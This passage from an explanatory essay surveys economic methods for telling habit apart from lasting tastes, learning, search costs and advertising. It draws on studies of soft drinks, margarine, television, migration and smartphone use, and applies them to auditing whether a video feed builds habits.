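The simple comparison leaves out x, the other influences on choice. Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou extended it in 2000 to include them, using only people for whom x was the same at the third and fourth choices. The logarithm of the ratio then equals γ plus β times the difference between x at the second choice and x at the third. Suppose that each extra advert before a category A video lowers its appeal by 0.2, and that users faced two adverts at the second choice and one at each of the third and fourth. If the logarithm of the ratio is 0.31, the analyst adds back 0.2 and gets a γ of 0.51. In practice the analyst also has to estimate β, using groups for whom x changed by different amounts.

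This requires a lot of data. When x can take any value, as a price can, exact matches never occur, and the analyst must use near matches. Quadrupling the sample then cuts the error by less than the usual half. Two sessions in a personalised feed hardly ever offer the same videos in the same positions, so matches there would be even rarer.

Honoré and Weidner removed the need for matching. They give every possible sequence a weight that depends on γ, β and the recorded circumstances. When γ and β are correct, the weights average to zero for every person, whatever her tastes, so the analyst searches for the values that make the average zero. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) extends the method to choices between more than two options.

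Dano and colleagues applied it to 47,933 purchases of soft drinks by 8,100 American households in 2019, sorted into five groups such as cola and citrus. Households bought from the same group as last time on 59% of occasions. A model that controlled for income, household size and race, but not for unrecorded tastes, gave loyalty coefficients between 1.5 and 2.5, which multiply the odds of a repeat purchase by 4.5 to 12. When the researchers allowed for any lasting tastes, the coefficients fell to between 0.02 and 0.29, the largest of which multiplies the odds by only 1.34. The estimated effect of price stayed at about −0.11 throughout. Nearly all of the apparent loyalty to a type of drink therefore came from lasting tastes that the demographic controls had missed.

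The method still assumes that a person's past choices do not alter her later circumstances. That is reasonable for supermarket prices, which do not respond to one household's shopping, but false for a feed. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) studies what an analyst can recover when past choices do shape later conditions, though the analyst must then model that feedback as well.

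### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Chamberlain argued that every test for state dependence requires assumptions. An analyst who can invent as many types of person as needed can always explain the records without past choices affecting present ones. Keane does not find this disturbing, because every conclusion drawn from data rests on some assumption. But it is useful to know how much of a conclusion comes from the records and how much from the model.

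Torgovitsky (2019) drops the logit formula in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment* and finds the range of answers the data allow. Each person has two potential choices on each occasion: the one she would make if she had just chosen A and the one she would make if she had just chosen B. Her previous choice affects her present one when these differ, but the records contain only one of them.

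Among the 1,000 users above, 340 chose A after A and another 340 chose B after B. The previous choice might have caused all 680 of these repeats, or none of them. The share of users who would repeat whichever option they had just chosen is therefore between 0 and 68%. Data from two occasions cannot narrow that range without further assumptions.

Longer records and mild assumptions can put bounds on state dependence, the effect of past choices on present ones. One such assumption is that people respond to their past in much the same way from one month to the next. A computer searches every mixture of potential choices (what people would choose after each possible past) that fits the records and the assumptions, and finds the smallest and largest effect. For American men of working age with a high-school education, Torgovitsky found that state dependence accounted for at least 30–40% of the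 persistence in unemployment over four months. A lower bound above zero is stronger evidence than a precise logit estimate because it doesn't require assuming a particular distribution of shocks or tastes. If an auditor's range includes zero, the evidence for state dependence depends on the logit model's extra assumptions.

### Records that begin in the middle

Most records start long after the behaviour did. A user may have watched celebrity videos for years before an app's log begins, so her first recorded choice reflects both her taste and any habit she had already formed. This is the *initial-conditions problem*. The sequence comparisons avoid it because they only compare people who started with the same choice, so there is no need to explain that choice. Models that estimate a distribution of tastes require an assumption about how the first choice arose.

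One common shortcut is to assume that nobody has any loyalty at the start. The model then attributes the first choice entirely to taste, including the part due to habit, and underestimates γ. The other is to treat starting loyalty as random. A fan of celebrity videos will usually be watching them when the records begin, but the model treats this as chance and attributes her later viewing of them to habit, so it overestimates γ.

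Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, measured both errors. They simulated 2,000 households making 30 shopping trips each, with a true average γ of 1. The estimate was 0.76 when they assumed no loyalty at the start and 3.04 when they treated initial loyalty as chance. These assumptions still mattered after 30 trips because 45% of the simulated households never left the brand they began with. The errors shrank with 100 trips but did not disappear.

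The researchers correct for this by calculating how likely a household with any given set of tastes is to start out loyal to each brand, and including that probability in the estimation. In the simulation, this method gave an estimate of 1.07. They then applied all three methods to real margarine purchases.

| Estimate of average γ | No loyalty at the start | Starting loyalty treated as chance | Corrected |
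|---|---|---|---|
| The 429 households of the earlier study | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| 1,829 households, 2006–2011 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |
| Those among the 1,829 with at least ten purchases | 0.79 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

Simonov and colleagues conclude that mishandling the start of the records can bias the coefficient by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Three of them, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, had assumed no loyalty at the start in their earlier study, and the correction raises that estimate by about 70%. These results contradict Keane, who had judged in his review that the problem matters little in supermarket data because the records are long.

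In the simulations, the true effect lay between the two flawed estimates, and the estimates were nearly equal when past choices had no effect. An analyst can therefore compute both and needs the slower correction only if they differ. This check fails when people tend to seek variety, so that choosing something once makes them less likely to choose it again.

The correction assumes that households' choices had settled into a stable pattern before the records began. This is plausible for margarine purchases but doubtful for someone who joined an app last month or whose feed the firm has just redesigned. Records that go back to the day a user signed up are better, although she may have brought habits from another app.

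Even the corrected coefficient for margarine is far above the 0.02 to 0.29 that Dano and colleagues found for soft drinks. Some of the gap may be real, because loyalty to a brand of margarine differs from loyalty to a type of drink, and some may come from the methods. Simonov and colleagues assumed that tastes for margarine follow a bell curve, which the earlier study had found inadequate for the same 429 households, while Dano and colleagues assumed no particular shape. Running both methods on the same purchases would show how much the choice of method matters. A coefficient from one product and one method is a poor guide to how strong habit is in a feed.

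### Warning signs in a reported estimate

| What the report does | Likely error in the state-dependence coefficient |
|---|---|
| Controls for age, income and similar traits but not for unrecorded tastes | Too high, perhaps several times over |
| Assumes bell-shaped tastes without trying a more flexible shape | Often too high |
| Finds a similar coefficient after shuffling each user's history | Too high, because the term is standing in for taste |
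| Has no price change, random placement or other outside event that altered past choices | Too high if moods last from one occasion to the next |
| Does not explain how it treats the first recorded choice | Too high or too low, depending on the shortcut |
| Includes only the last choice | Too low if habits build up slowly |
| Leaves out what the feed showed, or treats the feed as unaffected by the user | Usually too high, because a changed feed looks like habit |
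| Does not say how many users ever switched | Unknown, since a small minority may supply all the evidence |
| Gives the coefficient without converting it into probabilities or defining "last time" | Impossible to compare with other estimates |

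## Telling habit from learning, search costs and advertising

Suppose an analyst has controlled for lasting tastes and passing moods, and still finds that watching one celebrity video makes a user more likely to watch another. The first video had a causal effect, but it may have worked through learning, advertising or the difficulty of finding alternatives rather than through habit. Keane found broad agreement among researchers that past purchases affect later ones, but little agreement on why.

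The reason a user repeats a choice matters because some of these effects don't change taste. A user who sticks with celebrity videos only because she can't easily find anything else still has her old tastes, and would choose according to them if every option were equally visible. Learning does count as a change of taste, but new information could reverse it.

### Search costs

Shoppers rarely look at many products. Dubé and colleagues cite a study in which shoppers took an average of 13 seconds to choose after entering the aisle, and only 11% examined two or more products. Someone choosing that quickly may buy the same brand as last week because she knows where it is. If so, she should become less loyal when the shop makes a rival brand easier to notice. If she buys the brand because past purchases have made it more appealing to her, a display for a rival should not weaken that appeal.

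Dubé and colleagues tested this with orange juice, where 17.5% of the items that households chose were on display in the shop. Their model gave each brand j three possible additions to its utility:

γ₁ × (bought j last time) + γ₂ × (bought another brand last time, and j is on display) + δ × (j is on display)

If a household last bought Tropicana and the shop displays both Tropicana and Minute Maid, the general effect of a display, δ, cancels out, leaving Tropicana with an advantage of γ₁ − γ₂. This advantage would be zero if loyalty came entirely from search costs and displays removed those costs. But the estimated spread of loyalty across households was nearly identical whether or not the shop displayed rival brands.

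Displays raised sales. Including δ improved the model's score by 74 points, and γ₂ added another 21. The second gain is too large to dismiss, and may mean that displays weakened loyalty in some households and strengthened it in others. Even so, search costs cannot explain most of the loyalty among orange juice buyers. Shops seldom displayed margarine, so the test provides little evidence about loyalty among margarine buyers.

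On an app with a home screen, an experimenter could move other categories to the top for randomly chosen users and see whether those users return to celebrity videos less often. This requires a record of everything on the screen at each choice, including items the user ignored.

The test doesn't work on a full-screen feed with autoplay. The next video starts without any effort from the user, but finding something different takes several swipes or a search, so persistence may reflect search costs rather than habit. The experimenter also can't display an alternative beside the current video, only replace it. To remove the default's advantage, the experimenter would have to stop playback and offer several options at once.

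### Learning from experience

A shopper learns a lot from her first carton of a new juice and very little from her fiftieth. In the standard learning model, which Keane sets out, a buyer is unsure how good a brand is, and each use gives her a noisy signal of its quality. After N purchases, the variance that measures her uncertainty is:

σ²(N) = 1 / (1/σ₀² + N/σₑ²)

Here σ₀² is her initial uncertainty and σₑ² is the noise in each signal. Buyers who dislike risk prefer brands they know, so each purchase makes the next more likely. Keane reports estimates for laundry detergent of 0.053 for σ₀² and about 0.14 for σₑ². With these values, the first purchase reduces the buyer's uncertainty by 27%, and the twenty-first reduces what remains by only 4%. The model therefore predicts that the effect of a purchase fades with experience. It also predicts that only the total number of past purchases matters,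 whereas a habit stock gives more weight to recent ones.

Dubé and colleagues looked for this fading in two ways. First, they compared households whose main shopper was over 35 with younger ones, assuming that older shoppers had more experience, and found no clear difference in loyalty. Then they counted each household's purchases of each brand and let loyalty vary with the count. This improved the score by only 6 points for margarine and worsened it for orange juice, and the estimated change in loyalty with experience was centred on zero.

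They concluded that buying a brand makes it more appealing or, equivalently, that switching has a psychological cost. The loyalty effect remained after they tested whether moods, search or learning could explain it. Stockpiling was also an unlikely explanation, because households bought a single unit more than 80% of the time. But they acknowledged that these brands had been on sale for years, so households may have finished learning about them before the records began.

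New products provide a better test. Osborne (2007), in *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity*, studied detergent purchases in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, when three new liquid brands, including Surf, came onto the market. His model included both learning and switching costs. A household that has never bought Surf knows less about it than one that tried it and then bought Tide. A household that bought Surf last time also knows it, but unlike the Tide buyer, it wouldn't have to switch brands to buy Surf again.

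Learning about a product also divides the people who try it. Osborne estimated that households had similar expectations of the new brands before trying them and very different opinions afterwards. Some kept buying and others went back to their old brand. A habit would have made all of them more likely to buy again.

Osborne estimated that full information about the new brands would have raised their market shares by 24–58%, and that removing switching costs would have raised them by 12–23%. When he left switching costs out of the model, the estimated effect of information fell to 10–34%. An auditor who tests only for learning can therefore misestimate learning as well as miss habit.

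For a feed, the auditor needs each user's history from her first encounter with a creator or format. The main difficulty is that new items keep arriving. A user may know a comedian's work well without knowing whether today's video is any good, so learning may not fade, and an auditor may mistake its steady effect for habit. Osborne could estimate switching costs from long periods without new products, when little learning remained, but a feed has no such periods. Counting experience by creator instead of by video accounts only for knowledge that carries over from one video to the next.

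The feed's reactions to users cause a further problem. If a user skips a creator's first video and the system never shows her another, the record will look as if she tried the creator and decided against more, even though she had no second chance to choose.

### Reacting to news about quality

If people are still learning, information should change their choices even before they consume anything. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier account of the film experiment in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*. The experiment took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. The researchers randomly divided the 750 films most suited to each user into three groups. They recommended some, asked the user what she expected of others, and did neither for the rest. Asking about a film brought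 it to her attention without suggesting that she would like it.

Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the films the site neither recommended nor asked them about, about 1.4% of those it only asked about and about 3% of those it recommended. Recommendations also raised the chance that users opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, while asking alone did not raise it. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. According to the 2026 version, information had a particularly strong effect on less experienced users, as we would expect if users were learning.

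Asking people what they expect can help separate learning from habit. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, recommend measuring perceptions directly for this reason. Dubé and colleagues cite a study of established products that found very little learning once researchers added a survey of what shoppers already believed.

An app could ask some users how much they expect to enjoy a video and how sure they are, then give a random half of them reliable information about it. If users are still learning, those who are unsure should respond most. But Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, warn that the people who answer such questions are not typical and that their answers cover only a small part of the catalogue. Habitual users may also ignore the information, either because they no longer think about what to watch or because they already know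 it, and their behaviour would not show which.

### Not knowing what else is on

Even someone who knows her own tastes perfectly may not know what the alternatives are. Moshkin and Shachar (2002) applied this idea to American television in *The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence*. In their model, a viewer knows what is coming next on the channel she has been watching but has to make an effort to find out what is on elsewhere, and she stays if she doesn't look. Her previous choice affects her next one through what she knows, even if it adds nothing to her enjoyment.

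To separate lack of information from habit, they considered what happens when the shows on both channels get better or worse by the same amount. Suppose the next show on a viewer's channel is worth 6 to her and the one on the other channel is worth 5, which is also what she would guess. Now suppose both values fall by 3. If she stays out of habit, her chance of staying doesn't change, because the gap is still 1. If she stays for lack of information, she sees that her channel offers only 3 but still guesses that the other offers 5, so she becomes more likely to check, and some viewers who check will switch.

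After controlling for differences in taste, Moshkin and Shachar estimated that missing information contributed more than habit to repeat viewing for 71% of viewers. Earlier studies of television may therefore have mistaken a lack of information for attachment to a channel. Dubé and colleagues reached a different conclusion about margarine, perhaps because television offers something new every evening and margarine does not. A feed is more like television in this respect.

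On a feed, an experimenter could make both the next videos and the alternatives in another tab slightly worse for randomly chosen users. The experimenter would need to know how much each user values both sets. The platform's predictions are a poor substitute because they are based on past viewing, which may reflect habit. If the change hurts the next videos more than the alternatives, habitual users will also switch to the other tab, and the experimenter will wrongly blame missing information. Some users will close the app when both sets get worse, so the analysis has to treat leaving the app separately from switching within it.

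### Informative and persuasive advertising

Watching one thing often exposes people to advertisements for more of the same. A television channel runs trailers for its own shows, and an app may send notifications about creators whom a user has watched. Past choices can therefore affect later ones through advertising. Advertising may inform people about a product or make it more appealing in itself, for instance by giving it prestige.

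Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, argued that informative advertising should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, since the others already know what it is like. Prestige advertising should affect both groups. He tested this on a new yogurt, Yoplait 150, using records of households' purchases and the television advertisements they saw. Adamopoulos, in slides on the paper, explains that the product was suitable because nobody had tried it before its launch and yogurt doesn't keep long enough for households to stockpile it.

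The advertisements mainly affected people who had not yet tried the yogurt, so Ackerberg concluded that they worked mainly by informing people. He reached the same conclusion in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (2003), using a full learning model that allowed for both effects.

A platform could run this test by promoting a creator to randomly chosen users and comparing those who have watched the creator with those who have not. The best time is when the creator first joins, because later many of those who have never watched will be uninterested, and even a very informative promotion may not move them. A promotion for a new video also informs existing fans, who have not seen that video either. If they respond, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the promotion persuaded rather than informed them. The bedtime campaign's celebrity videos raise the same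 question, since they may have advertised other celebrity videos.

Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, found a way to run such a test when every product is new. A trailer that informs viewers should attract those whom the show suits and put off the rest. A trailer that only makes the show more appealing would not put people off. Anand and Shachar combined the viewing records of 1,675 Americans during one week in 1995 with a list of every trailer the four main networks showed.

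To set persuasion aside, Anand and Shachar compared people who had seen equal numbers of trailers for each of the competing shows. They scored how well a show matched a viewer by comparing her age, gender and family status with those of its characters. The chosen show scored 0.07 higher than the average of its rivals among people who had seen no trailers, and 0.29 higher among those who had seen at least one trailer for each show. People who care more about finding the right show may also see more trailers, so they built a model that accounts for how people come to see trailers. In one case from the model, one trailer reduced a viewer's chance of watching a show that suited her poorly from 36% to 18%.

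A platform could measure users' tastes and then show previews to randomly chosen users. Random choice is essential because previews normally go to likely viewers. These viewers may all become more likely to watch after seeing a preview, which makes information look like persuasion. Autoplay makes the test harder to interpret because the opening seconds of a video are both a preview and part of watching it.

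### When the feed controls what people can learn

Repeated experience does not always teach people what they like. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026), a person's tastes never change, but she doesn't know them and has to work them out from what she consumes. Each item combines several features, and she observes only her total enjoyment:

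u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + ε

Each x is the amount of a feature in the item, and each β is how much she values that feature. α is a baseline she already knows, and ε is noise. She estimates the βs by regression, using all the items she has consumed so far. When an item turns out better or worse than she expected, she adjusts her estimates.

Suppose celebrities and comedy are each worth 10 to a user, but she thinks celebrities are worth 12 and comedy 8. She expects a video with equal parts of both to give her 20, and on average it does, so she has no reason to correct either estimate. A video with two parts comedy to one part celebrity gives her 30 when she expected 28. If she is equally unsure about both features and ignores noise, she raises her estimate for comedy to 8.8 and her estimate for celebrities, which was already too high, to 12.4.

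A provider can also slow learning without knowing what mistakes a person has made. Suppose a user has watched one celebrity interview, one comedy sketch without celebrities and ten sketches with them. For both comedy and celebrities, the variance of her estimate of the feature's value is 0.52 times the variance of the noise. Ten more sketches with celebrities would reduce this only to 0.51, because she would learn more only about the combined value of the two features. Five more celebrity interviews and five more sketches without celebrities would instead reduce it to 0.10.

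Della Lena and colleagues prove that, for items of a fixed total size, repeating the most common combination of features slows learning the most. Learning speeds up the most in the next step when people are shown the combination they have explored least. Over the long run, people learn fastest by trying each feature separately and equally often.

In their model, a monopolist who cares mainly about future profits preserves a customer's mistake if the product she overrates is worth more to him than the product that suits her best would be if she understood its value. Otherwise he helps her discover the better product. These results are mathematical, and real users may not assign credit as a regression does, or may look for other videos themselves. But the results show how a feed could change what people choose from a given set of options without changing the underlying value of each feature.

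The test for fading can also mislead an auditor. A user who has watched hundreds of similar combinations may have learned little about their parts. Her behaviour would then stay constant as she watched more, and the auditor would probably mistake it for habit.

An experimenter could check whether users are still learning or acting from habit by showing randomly chosen users the features separately, such as comedy without celebrities. People who were still learning should change their choices after a few informative videos, while people with a habit should change more slowly. The auditor needs a record of the features in each video a user has watched. If the platform's labels leave out the feature that matters to a user, such as a presenter's voice, the videos meant to separate the features may still combine that one with others. If they do, the user will learn nothing new, and the auditor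 will again mistake stalled learning for habit.

| Mechanism | Prediction that separates it from habit | Test on a feed | Likely false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search costs | Repeat choices fall when alternatives are easy to see | Display other categories to randomly chosen users | Habit, when autoplay makes continuing easier than leaving |
| Learning from experience | The effect of each choice fades, and a first try divides people into fans and former users | Follow users from their first encounter with a creator | Habit, because new videos keep learning going |
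| Learning from news | Unsure users respond most to reliable information | Ask what users expect, then inform a random half | Learning ruled out, when the people who answer are already well informed |
| Missing information about alternatives | Making all options equally worse leads more people to look elsewhere | Lower the quality of the next videos and the alternatives together | Missing information, when the change hurts the next videos more |
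| Informative advertising | Promotions move newcomers more than experienced users, and put off people whom the item doesn't suit | Randomise promotions and previews | Persuasion, when fans learn about a new video or previews reach only likely viewers |
| Learning stalled by similar combinations | Choices change after a few videos that separate the features | Show features separately to randomly chosen users | Habit, because long experience has taught users little |

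## How strong and how lasting ordinary habits are

Habits change what people consume even when nobody tries to form them. Before calling a drift in viewing unusual, an auditor has to know how much drift ordinary habits would cause and how long it would last.

Economists usually work this out from the habit stock, the fading total of past consumption. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment on smartphone use, write it as:

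sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is consumption in period t, sₜ is the stock at the start of the period, and ρ is the share of the total that carries over into the next period. If ρ is 0.75, a quarter of the total is lost each period. λ is the extra consumption that each unit of stock causes.

Suppose a one-week promotion leads a user to watch 100 more celebrity videos than she otherwise would, and λ is 0.2. If ρ is 0.5, 50 units of extra stock remain in week two, so she watches 10 extra videos. Those 10 add to the stock, so week three begins with 0.5 × (50 + 10) = 30 extra units, and she watches 6 extra videos. Each week's extra viewing after week two is ρ(1 + λ), or 0.6, times the previous week's. If ρ is 0.75, the factor is 0.9.

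| Extra videos watched | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.75 | 15 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

The two habits look similar in week two but very different in week eight. A single measurement after a shock cannot distinguish them, because a large λ with a small ρ gives the same first reading as a small λ with a large ρ.

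With a habit of this kind, a long-standing user's viewing stays level once each week's viewing adds as much to her habit stock as fades. Habit causes drift only when the two are out of balance, such as when a user is new and her stock is still empty, or when the feed changes what it shows.

### Estimates from the growth of spending

Most published estimates of habit come from spending. In the usual model, a person judges her consumption against what she is used to, so her utility depends on cₜ − θcₜ₋₁, where c is consumption and θ is the strength of the habit. A sudden jump in spending raises the standard by which she will judge next year, so she prefers to spread a rise over several years. After some approximation, this gives an equation that researchers can estimate:

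growthₜ = θ × growthₜ₋₁ + other influences + error

The other influences include interest rates, income and changes in the household. If θ is 0.4, a household whose spending grows 10 percentage points more than usual this year will see 4 points of extra growth next year and 1.6 the year after.

*Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015) covers 567 estimates of this parameter from 69 studies. The median was 0.4, but the average was 0.1 in studies of individual households and 0.6 in studies of national totals. The published version (2017) covers 597 estimates from 81 studies and reports the same two averages. The gap between them remained about 0.5 after the researchers controlled for 30 other features of the studies.

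Part of the gap probably comes from adding households together. In a national total, changes peculiar to each household cancel out while slow changes common to all of them remain, so the total is smoother than a single household's spending. Errors in household records can make habits look weaker than they are. If a family overstates its food spending in one year, the records show a jump followed by a fall, and a few such errors can hide a real habit. An auditor should therefore not use the smoothness of a platform-wide trend in celebrity viewing to measure the strength of a typical user's habit.

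Estimates from monthly data were also about 0.3 lower than others. Havránek and colleagues explain that more goods are durable over a month than over a year. For example, few people who bought shoes in March buy another pair in April. Similarly, a user who watched a comedian's whole back catalogue on Sunday may want none of it on Monday, so daily feed records could show the opposite of a habit while monthly records show a strong one.

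Havránek and colleagues also separate a person's own habits from "keeping up with the Joneses", in which she judges her consumption against that of the people around her. Estimates of the second effect were about 0.2 higher. Users who watch what their friends are talking about could drift together for this reason, and comparing each user only with her own past would miss this social influence.

### Foresight, and the trouble with milk

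People who know they are forming a habit may take that into account. In Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), consumers plan ahead and understand that consuming more now will make them want more later. Becker and Murphy call a good addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. This definition covers cigarettes and heroin but also religion, jogging, music and television, so an addiction in this sense is not necessarily harmful.

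Their main test is whether people respond to a price change before it happens. Suppose a smoker learns that the tax on cigarettes will go up next year. If she looks ahead, she cuts down now, because smoking this year would leave her with stronger cravings when cigarettes become more expensive. A smoker who forms habits without looking ahead changes nothing until the tax rises.

The theory also allows a habit to keep growing on its own. In the earlier example, raising λ to 0.4 while ρ is 0.75 gives a factor of 1.05, so the effect of a single promotion would grow by 5% a week after it ended. In Becker and Murphy's account, the growth stops at some high level, where additional stock adds less to the appeal of consuming. People who start below a threshold drift towards zero instead, but a temporary shock, such as a stressful period, can push someone over it permanently. Strongly addictive goods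 therefore tend to have many abstainers, many heavy users and few people in between. Strong habits could produce the same pattern among viewers of a category even if the feed treated everyone alike, so the pattern alone would not prove to an auditor that the feed was driving people to extremes.

Economists have mostly tested the theory with an equation that includes consumption in the next period:

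cₜ = b₀ + b₁cₜ₋₁ + b₂pₜ + b₃cₜ₊₁

Here p is the price. A positive b₁ indicates habit. A positive b₃ is supposed to indicate foresight, on the reasoning that people who plan to consume more next year have a reason to consume more now.

Next year's figure helps to predict this year's in any series that moves slowly. Suppose milk drinkers have no habit and don't plan ahead, but each year's departure from average consumption is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random shock. The best prediction of one year's departure from those of the years before and after gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or 0.497. An economist who fitted the equation directly would wrongly conclude that milk drinkers have a strong habit and excellent foresight.

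Researchers try to avoid this with *instruments*, outside variables such as past and future prices that stand in for past and future consumption. Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), showed that the problem remains. They applied the standard method to national totals for Canada and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, milk more so than cigarettes. Their simulations produced the same false result when consumption was highly persistent, when demand caused even a little of the variation in prices, or when they used more instruments than the equation required.

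Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, trace the fault to the equation. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy it, and all but one eventually explode. They derived an equation for the one stable path and estimated that instead. The new equation leaves out future consumption and uses next year's price to test whether consumers look ahead. Dragone and Raggi then returned to the Canadian data.

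| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) | Foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 (0.02) | Yes |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 (0.17) | Not detected |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 (0.05) | Not detected |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 (0.12) | Not detected |

The new method removes the embarrassing result, although the estimate for milk is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable response to future prices. The first column matters more for an audit. Egg consumption is almost as persistent as cigarette consumption, and Dragone and Raggi's simulations show that aggregate data overstate persistence. A high coefficient on past consumption in such data is therefore not evidence that a product is unusually habit-forming.

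### What happens when people move

Someone who moves to another city finds different products and prices there. If she and her new neighbours use the same shops and still buy different things, the difference must come from something in her past.

In *The evolution of brand preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow combined data on Americans' purchases of packaged goods with records of where the buyers had lived. When people moved between states, their purchases shifted at once about 60% of the way from the brands popular in their old state to those popular in the new one. Half of the remaining gap was still there after 20 years. The researchers attribute 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares to preferences formed by past experience.

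A gap that takes 20 years to halve shrinks by less than 1% in twelve weeks, so in an experiment of that length an old habit would look the same as a lasting taste. How well an auditor can separate heterogeneity from state dependence therefore depends partly on how long they watch. Many of the stable differences between an app's users today may be habits that earlier feeds or television helped to form.

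In *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India* (2013), David Atkin argues that people grow up to prefer the foods they ate as children, which were cheap because they were locally abundant. Regional tastes therefore come to favor foods suited to the local soil and climate. A feed could similarly lead users to prefer whatever its catalogue has a lot of, even if nobody chose the catalogue to shape their tastes.

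Atkin's *The Caloric Costs of Culture* found that people who move between Indian states get fewer calories for each rupee they spend on food than their neighbours do. A family from a rice-growing state, for example, may go on buying rice after settling where wheat is cheaper. According to MIT News, the shortfall was still 5.3% among impoverished households, who had the strongest reason to adapt. The migrants whose tastes suited local prices worst would have eaten 7% more calories with their neighbours' tastes. An earlier version of Atkin's work on trade reports that the difference disappears only two generations after the move.

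Neither study isolates the effect of repetition. A migrant may not know how to cook the local staple, or may buy a brand because her parents trusted it. Migrants also differ from people who do not move. But both studies compare people with access to the same shops, a comparison that is not possible with most feed records, and both find that a migrant's past can affect what they buy for decades.

### Shocks that last a day or an evening

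Short disruptions can also change behaviour for a long time. In February 2014, a strike closed part of the London Underground for two days, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used travel-card records to compare commuters whose usual route was disrupted with those whose route was not. About one in twenty of the disrupted commuters kept to a new route afterwards. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that commuters learned something during the strike that they could not see from the map. If they had chosen routes by habit alone, two days away from a route they had taken for years would have made little difference.

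Persistence in television viewing sets in much faster and is a closer parallel to autoplay. Esteves-Sorenson and Perretti (2012), in *Micro-costs*, studied viewers in Italy, who could switch between six main channels with a remote control. When demand for one programme was 10% higher, the audience for the next programme on the same channel was 2–4% larger. More men watched the news when it followed a programme that appealed to men, and likewise for women, although the news itself was the same.

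If that carry-over were 3% for every 10% and continued at that rate, a 10% gain would fall to 3% for the next programme, 0.9% for the one after and 0.3% for the third. The carry-over might reflect only the small effort of picking up the remote. It would be too brief to explain a change in taste over twelve weeks, but it could still inflate a state-dependence coefficient estimated from one video to the next.

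### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* supplies the most useful numbers for an audit because it created a shock at random and measured how it faded. Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. An app recorded each person's time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which totaled 153 minutes a day at the start.

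A random quarter of participants could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, up to $150. That works out to $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They learned of the offer three weeks before it began, which let the researchers look for foresight as well as habit.

| Period | Difference in daily use between paid and unpaid participants |
|---|---|
| Three weeks after the announcement, before payment began | −5 minutes |
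| Three weeks of payment | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks after payment ended | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

In the researchers' model, the last three figures are enough to estimate ρ, which equals 12/19 minus 19/56. This is 0.29 with the rounded figures and 0.299 with the exact ones, so the habit stock loses about 70% every three weeks. Use recovers more slowly than that because people who are still using their phones less are adding less to the stock. The corresponding λ is 1.15, and the effect on use in each period is ρ(1 + λ), or 0.64, times the effect in the period before. If the pattern continued, the effect would halve about every five weeks, leaving 8 minutes in the third period after payment ended and 5 in the fourth.

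Participants hardly reacted to the announcement of the bonus. Cutting down before payments started, especially just before, would have made the bonus easier to earn. But the small reduction came mainly in the first half of the waiting period, and in the second half it was about 12% of what full foresight would imply. Yet participants correctly predicted that their reduction in use would outlast the payments. They seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge. This counts against the argument that users must have weighed and accepted whatever habits they form on an app.

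The researchers assigned the second treatment independently of the first. It offered 60% of participants the daily time limits that Brown cites as evidence of second-order desires. The limits participants chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because they could postpone a limit when they reached it. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps.

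### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The calculation has three steps.

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so a price of $1 an hour would reduce it by about 22.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24 minutes, as much as a price of $1.09 an hour would. The researchers take this as the strength of temptation, meaning the extra pull at the moment of use that people would not have chosen in advance.
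3. Without temptation, people would use the apps less, their habit stocks would shrink, and they would then use them less again. With the estimated ρ and λ, this roughly doubles the effect to 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

The third step is the weakest, because it depends on the model. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits faded, but it declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers suggest that people lost some motivation to keep using the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. On the other hand, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If some remained, the true share would be higher, and most of their alternative calculations give higher figures.

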